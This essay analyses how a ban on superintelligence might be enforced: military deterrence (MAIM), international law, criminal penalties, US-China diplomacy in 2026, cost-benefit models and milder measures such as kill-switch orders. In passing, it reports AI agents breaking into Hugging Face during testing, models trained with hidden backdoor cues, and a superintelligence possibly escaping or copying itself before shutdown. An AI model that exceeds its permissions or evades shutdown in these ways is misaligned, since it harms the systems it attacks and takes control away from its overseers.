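Yudkowsky and Soares take a more diplomatic tone in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, though their policy has changed less. They write that military force "may be required" if a state is determined to press ahead, and that the treaty's members should make the threat clear beforehand so that they never have to carry it out. But they would still accept limited military action, "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate".

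Proponents cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. It shows that governments are willing to attack such sites, but it did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2026 President Trump was still telling Xi Jinping that "Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, Iraq expanded its secret uranium enrichment work, and inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. China and Russia also have nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which Iran and Iraq did not.

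### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Governments might also restrain each other without a formal agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower expected to be destroyed if it launched a nuclear attack.

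Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state that built a superintelligence and controlled it could dominate every other state, while one that lost control would endanger everybody. Rivals would want to stop the project in either case, and they probably could, since large data centres are hard to defend. A government that understands this should expect sabotage and so has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to begin with spying and covert interference, and they regard physical attacks as a late resort that would probably be unnecessary.

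"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states are already in a standoff, in which each can sabotage a rival's AI project, and that this works without long treaty negotiations. It doubts that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the very abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating. That criticism of a voluntary pause is fair, but it applies less to MIRI's later draft agreement, which includes inspectors and the threat of force.

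Nuclear deterrence relies on the ability to hit back after an attack, but MAIM has to work before the rival succeeds, since a state with a superintelligence might be able to block further sabotage. The threat is therefore useless if nobody notices the project in time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. Neither condition would hold if the breakthrough came in a small laboratory.

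Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections, instead of relying on spies alone. They also hope that AI systems could one day do the inspecting and report whether a project is dangerous without revealing its secrets. Inspections would help, but MAIM would then need much the same verification as a treaty. AI inspectors might also be unreliable. METR already faced this problem when it used an OpenAI model to help investigate the Hugging Face attack.

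Governments can also see a threat where there is none. Suppose that one in 50 suspicious data centres is really running a forbidden project, that intelligence agencies correctly identify 90% of those, and that they wrongly accuse 5% of the harmless ones. The share of accusations that are correct is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

Nearly three-quarters of the attacks would hit a harmless target. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. He later admitted he had made them up.

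Critics also worry about escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on the steps of escalation beforehand, build large data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them. These precautions against misunderstanding are sensible, but AI companies have good reasons to strengthen their security, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want them to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. A company can hardly keep out every criminal while remaining vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

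It is also unclear what a government would have to do to provoke an attack. The paper's main candidate is AI research that runs entirely without people, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. There are many degrees of automation between the two and no obvious boundary. A nervous rival might consider the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic close enough to full automation to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. A government would then know that its rivals might attack, but not exactly what would provoke them. A numerical threshold such as the treaty's 10^24 operations is a crude measure of danger, but both sides could tell when somebody had crossed it.

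Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time while governments develop ways to check on each other, and do not expect it to last for decades. MAIM is quite convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do anyway, but it looks like a worse policy choice than a treaty with the same inspections and clearer limits, if governments can get one.

### Self-defence under the UN Charter

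The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on that article and adds that self-defence against superintelligence may have to be pre-emptive. Even reckless training of a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so the argument depends on a broad reading of the Charter.

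Many international lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They often quote the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run with three months to go leaves time for sanctions and diplomacy. Supporters of pre-emption can answer that the usual rule assumes a state can still defend itself at the last minute, which may not be true against superintelligence. This is a serious argument, but governments rejected a similar one in 1981, when the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

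The doctrine of necessity covers dangers that nobody intends, but it does not excuse aggression against another state. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. International lawyers still cite the case as an example of necessity, but bombing an abandoned ship is very different from attacking a staffed data centre on a rival's territory.

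Treaty members could agree in advance not to treat certain attacks as aggression, as the MIRI draft provides. Their agreement would not bind countries outside the treaty, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace. That would be the soundest legal basis for a strike, but China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France can each veto the authorisation. The law could therefore permit an attack on a small country with no powerful allies, but almost certainly not on the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

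### An international crime

Some campaigners would rather prosecute the makers than bomb their computers. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could extend the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". The International Criminal Court can try such crimes, but the current definition requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The court also generally requires intent and knowledge, so a maker who was only reckless would escape conviction. The word "deliberately" in the footnote creates the same problem, since most makers believe they are working for the people of Earth.

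The campaign to make ecocide, or severe environmental destruction, an international crime offers a better model. In 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding it to the statute of the International Criminal Court. A panel of lawyers had earlier defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts by people who know that severe damage is substantially likely. A similar offence for building superintelligence would not require intent to harm or any actual harm.

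The court would still have limited reach. It cannot try companies, the United States and China are not members, and a new crime would bind only the members that accepted it. If Britain accepted it, the court could try Google DeepMind's staff in London, including Americans, but not Google's executives for what they did in California.

A treaty that requires each member to punish the makers at home or hand them over would probably achieve more. Treaties against aircraft hijacking work this way, and the MIRI draft would require its members to penalise forbidden research. Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, so an American ban alone would do little to stop a laboratory in a country without one.

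American prosecutors could still wait for a foreign executive to travel. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, because the United States wanted to try her for misleading a bank about business in Iran. Within days China detained two Canadians. It released them in September 2021, after American prosecutors made a deal with Meng and let her go home. China would presumably react more strongly to the arrest of its leading AI scientist than it did to a bank fraud case.

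### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have both begun to talk about the risks of AI, but neither has proposed banning superintelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's name for AI, and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue".

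US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American position on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command, while still competing for supremacy in AI. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He is therefore unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

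China's language is closer to that of people who worry about losing control of AI. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He did not say which systems China would stop building. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it would not prevent a company from training a superintelligence for civilian use.

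The warning channel matches an early step in the MIRI plan, which starts with joint declarations and hotlines. Under that plan, governments tell each other about large training runs and data centres before they accept any limits. But the United States and China still disagree strongly about chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times reported. The rule is meant to help the US compete, but enforcing it should teach American officials more about who rents computing power and where, which they would also need to know to enforce a ban.

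## What severe penalties could cost, and how milder rules compare

An enforced ban would delay the benefits of superintelligence along with the danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will soon die without it. The threat of prison would do further harm by changing where people work, what they report and how closely the state watches them.

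### Cures that arrive late

Bostrom assumes that the average person alive has 40 years left. A superintelligence that worked as intended would reverse ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which amounts to about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everybody, launching it now instead of never raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% would be worth taking.

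That startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If they gained two, it would be

1 − 40/42 ≈ 4.8%,

which is just under the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and less than half the 10% median in the edition of September 2026.

People can also wait while safety research continues, so Bostrom adds a timing model. Let p be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Waiting helps only if

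p(m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%. With these values, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year (r of about 0.105), people should launch at once unless the risk is above 19%.

But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of 8.2 billion people. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming a constant death rate, although today's rate is much lower and would rise as the people now alive grow old. With 0.76%, the limit drops to about 6%, so someone who puts the danger at 10% should wait. On Bostrom's figure, the same person should launch immediately.

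The model also places all the danger at launch. Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the capability quickly, then perhaps pause for months or a few years to study the system before releasing it widely. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a superintelligence might escape before anyone had finished studying it.

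Bostrom does not claim to have settled the policy question, and a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on its numbers. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom is most convincing about whom a delay would harm. Old and sick people, like the man who told Rep. Ansari that he had terminal lung cancer, have the most to gain from haste, while healthy young people would do better to wait. A legislator who supports a ban should be willing to admit to that man that he has more to lose from a delay than most people do.

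Supporters can answer that many cures don't need superintelligence, since narrow systems like AlphaFold already help biologists. Bostrom himself doubts that even AI close to human level would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials. But the American bill would also pause work on large general models, which scientists already use, so it could slow medical progress long before anyone was close to superintelligence.

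### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a ban lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%. (All the inputs in this example are invented.) Among 8.2 billion people, it averts

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million

expected deaths. Suppose that it also delays, by ten years, medical advances that would prevent 6 million deaths a year. The delay costs 60 million lives, so the ban comes out ahead by 22 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

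| Assumption | Expected deaths averted (millions) | Deaths from delay (millions) | Balance (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 82 | 60 | +22 |
| The ban lowers the risk only to 4.5% | 41 | 60 | −19 |
| The delay lasts 20 years | 82 | 120 | −38 |
| The advances would prevent all 62 million deaths a year | 82 | 620 | −538 |
| Most medical AI stays legal, so the ban delays advances that would prevent only 1 million deaths a year | 82 | 10 | +72 |
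| The ban lowers the risk from 10% to 5% | 410 | 60 | +350 |
| Work moves to a careless rival, and the risk rises from 5% to 6% | −82 | 60 | −142 |

With the original delay, the ban breaks even if it lowers the risk by

60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percentage points.

The size of the danger matters here only because it limits how much risk a ban can remove. Someone who thinks the risk is 50%, but that a ban would not change it, has no reason to support one on these grounds. The expected medical benefits matter just as much. If superintelligence would end all death, 7.6% of humanity would die because of a ten-year delay, and even removing the whole 5% risk would not make up for those deaths.

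The American bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. At 6 million a year, deaths from the delay pass 82 million after about 14 years, unless researchers find the same cures in other ways.

So far the example ignores future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Suppose 100 billion people would otherwise live in the future, and each counts as much as someone alive today. Lowering the risk by one percentage point then saves another billion expected lives, and the ban breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.73. Even if each future person counts only a tenth as much, the benefit is 182 million lives, against 60 million lost.

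Concern for future generations is a better argument for a long delay than for a permanent ban. A superintelligence that people could control might protect later generations from pandemics and wars, and a permanent ban would give up that protection. Bostrom left future generations out of his 2026 models, but he notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could in theory be best for them if the delays reduced the risk of extinction.

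### Work that moves abroad or into the army

In the example, a ban does the most harm when it moves the work to someone more careless. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive research underground or towards less cooperative countries. The threat of prison also gives staff a personal reason to leave the country. American authorities can still fine a company that moves abroad if it sells its products in America, but they would struggle to arrest an engineer who moved to Abu Dhabi before starting the forbidden work.

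ControlAI makes a similar argument against banning new data centres in the United States. Companies could instead build them in the United Arab Emirates or China, or spend the money on better training methods. It cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, may have cost $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73.

ControlAI thinks countries should ban superintelligence itself without waiting for others, because nobody could control it. But it thinks a country that banned the precursors before others did would be disarming unilaterally, because armies, scientists and businesses use them too. By that reasoning, the American bill goes too far, because its pause on large models would start before any other country had agreed to one.

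Bostrom expects that exempting the armed forces from a ban would increase secrecy, interest in destructive uses and the risk of a coup. He also fears that the authorities needed to enforce a pause could push society toward totalitarianism. ControlAI is more worried about AI companies. It quotes the head of one, who calls such companies the "next tier of risk" after governments that might use AI to seize power.

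A law that exempts nobody deals with both fears, which is a good reason for it to cover the armed forces, as the British draft does. The agency that enforces the ban would still gain some power. Officials who test and confiscate illegal models would temporarily hold some of the most dangerous systems in the country, so someone outside the agency should check that the officials destroy them.

### Silence about failures

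Much of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from OpenAI, which let in outside investigators and published an unflattering account. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack under existing state law. He alleged that OpenAI had knowingly tested experimental technology without adequate safeguards and said the attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

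The suit may be justified, and because it is civil, it can't send anyone to prison. But other companies' lawyers will notice that it followed a detailed disclosure. If their clients also faced 20 years in prison, the lawyers would probably advise them to investigate less and put less in writing.

Aviation partly solves this problem by letting American pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though the waiver does not cover crimes. An AI law could similarly protect people who promptly report an accidental breach, while treating concealment as a serious offence. The British draft has similar rules.

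Safety researchers need a separate exemption, because they sometimes create dangerous behaviour in order to study it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when they saw a hidden cue, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The finding was useful, but a cautious university might refuse to allow a similar experiment under a law against improving a model's ability to hack or manipulate people. A licence for small, isolated experiments would solve most of this problem, although companies would try to use it for ordinary development.

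### Choosing whom to prosecute

An OpenAI spokesman told reporters that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Any company accused of wrongdoing has a reason to say this, but the complaint would deserve more attention in a criminal case, where a prosecutor could destroy one company and leave its rivals alone.

American courts would offer little protection against selective prosecution. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a case about racial bias in drug prosecutions, the Supreme Court held that defendants seeking government records to prove such bias first had to produce some evidence that prosecutors had declined to charge similar people of other races. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each could be accused of a slightly different violation, so a defendant would have difficulty finding a similar company that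 had not been prosecuted.

Supporters can fairly reply that prosecutors have this power over every crime. But the consequences are greater here because dissolving one AI company could hand its customers to a competitor that is friendlier to the president. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring an independent regulator to decide whether to recommend charges and to publish its reasons whenever it doesn't.

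### Watching private computers

Kerry Thomson, the mayor of Bloomington, Indiana, vetoed the city's ordinance partly because of concerns about surveillance. She said the possible need "to monitor private digital activity is especially troubling" because the city had recently strengthened its protections against government surveillance, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city could not currently enforce it but hoped it would encourage other cities to act.

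Supporters can answer that nobody trains a frontier model on a laptop, so inspectors need to watch only large data centres. That is a good answer today, but better methods would weaken it every year. Suppose that superintelligence would take 10^28 operations with current methods, a thousand times the American bill's threshold. A hundred of the AI chips common in 2023 would need almost 8,000 years. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the same result would take

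10^28 / 3^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations

after ten years, and the same hundred chips could finish in about seven weeks.

Progress may well slow before then, and a ban that also restricted research would slow it further. But a government enforcing a permanent ban might eventually have to choose between watching thousands of small businesses and accepting that some of them could break the law undetected. Bostrom considers an even harder case, in which superintelligence could run on ordinary consumer hardware and nobody could govern it. A ban with an expiry date would at least force legislators to decide openly whether they wanted the extra surveillance.

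### Attacks on AI company staff

Some people fear that calling AI developers a threat to humanity will encourage attacks on them. Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt.

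Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). According to the federal complaint, he wrote that he planned to kill Altman, referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to list other AI chief executives (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

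The public defender for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and called the case a "property crime, at best", according to WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026). The district attorney denies that prosecutors overcharged him. A judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 8 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

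In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told police a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI later said it had removed him that year and was committed to nonviolence.

Groups that want to stop or pause AI development condemned the April attack. In *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible." PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public forum over about two years but had no role in the group. None explicitly called for violence, although moderators had issued a warning about one. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking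 about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

Goldman quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, who thinks predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without a call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing campaigners for regulation with violent extremists, and says that ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone.

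One case is not enough to tell whether campaigning prevents more violence than it inspires. Campaigners can still reduce the risk of violence by being honest about uncertainty and directing their anger at what companies do instead of at named people.

Legal punishment is also different from private violence. A legislature announces in advance what is forbidden, a prosecutor has to prove the case, and the accused can mount a defense and appeal, whereas an attacker decides alone that someone deserves to die. If someone attacked an executive because of calculations of expected deaths, the company would appoint a replacement and probably become more secretive, and the public might stop listening to warnings about AI. The 20-year sentence in the American bill does not permit anyone to attack an AI developer, whether or not Congress passes the bill.

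### Licences, audits and emergency orders

Several milder measures would avoid some of these costs. None of them would send a developer to prison just for building superintelligence.

| Measure | What it could prevent | When it acts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, like the American bill's charters | Training without an approved plan | Before training | Companies building or selling advanced AI |
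| Audits under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Companies ignoring their own safety rules | During development and use | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act | Further damage from a system that people can still stop | Once a serious danger appears | Generally, systems that used over $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
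| Fines under the EU's AI Act | Poor testing and unreported serious incidents | After a breach | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU |
| White House accord | Careless management at companies that keep their promises | When a company chooses to act | The companies that signed it |

Licences are the closest substitute for a ban because they apply before anyone has built the system. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing development that meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he doubts that officials could write precise enough standards. Licensing also needs a penalty for companies that operate without a licence, so criminal law might still have a role.

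Under the audit proposal, government-licensed auditors would check whether the largest developers followed their own published safety rules and whether those rules were adequate. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Staff who suffered retaliation for lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law could get their jobs back, with double back pay.

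These protections would make silence less likely, but the auditors' position is weaker than it should be. The developers would hire them, and nobody could sue them over losses caused by a model they had audited. The government could revoke an auditor's licence for a material failure of independence, but only if it detected the failure. The draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development for three years, so a weak federal rule could replace a stronger state one.

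Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) says that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit a model's abilities or access to it, suspend it or shut it down completely. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost $20 million a day, or

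$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

a year. Both ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI support the bill, although they disagree about the American ban.

This looks like the best of the milder measures for an accident like the one at Hugging Face, because officials could respond in proportion to the danger and a mistaken order would do limited harm. It would not help against a superintelligence that could copy itself elsewhere before the order arrived.

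The European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion, enough to make it take testing seriously but not to stop it from pursuing superintelligence. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It carries no penalty, so companies might keep those promises only while it suits them.

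The revenue thresholds in the two American proposals could exempt some companies that are trying to build superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence, cofounded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said when it started in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company that kept to such a plan could work for years without earning the $500 million that would bring it under either law.
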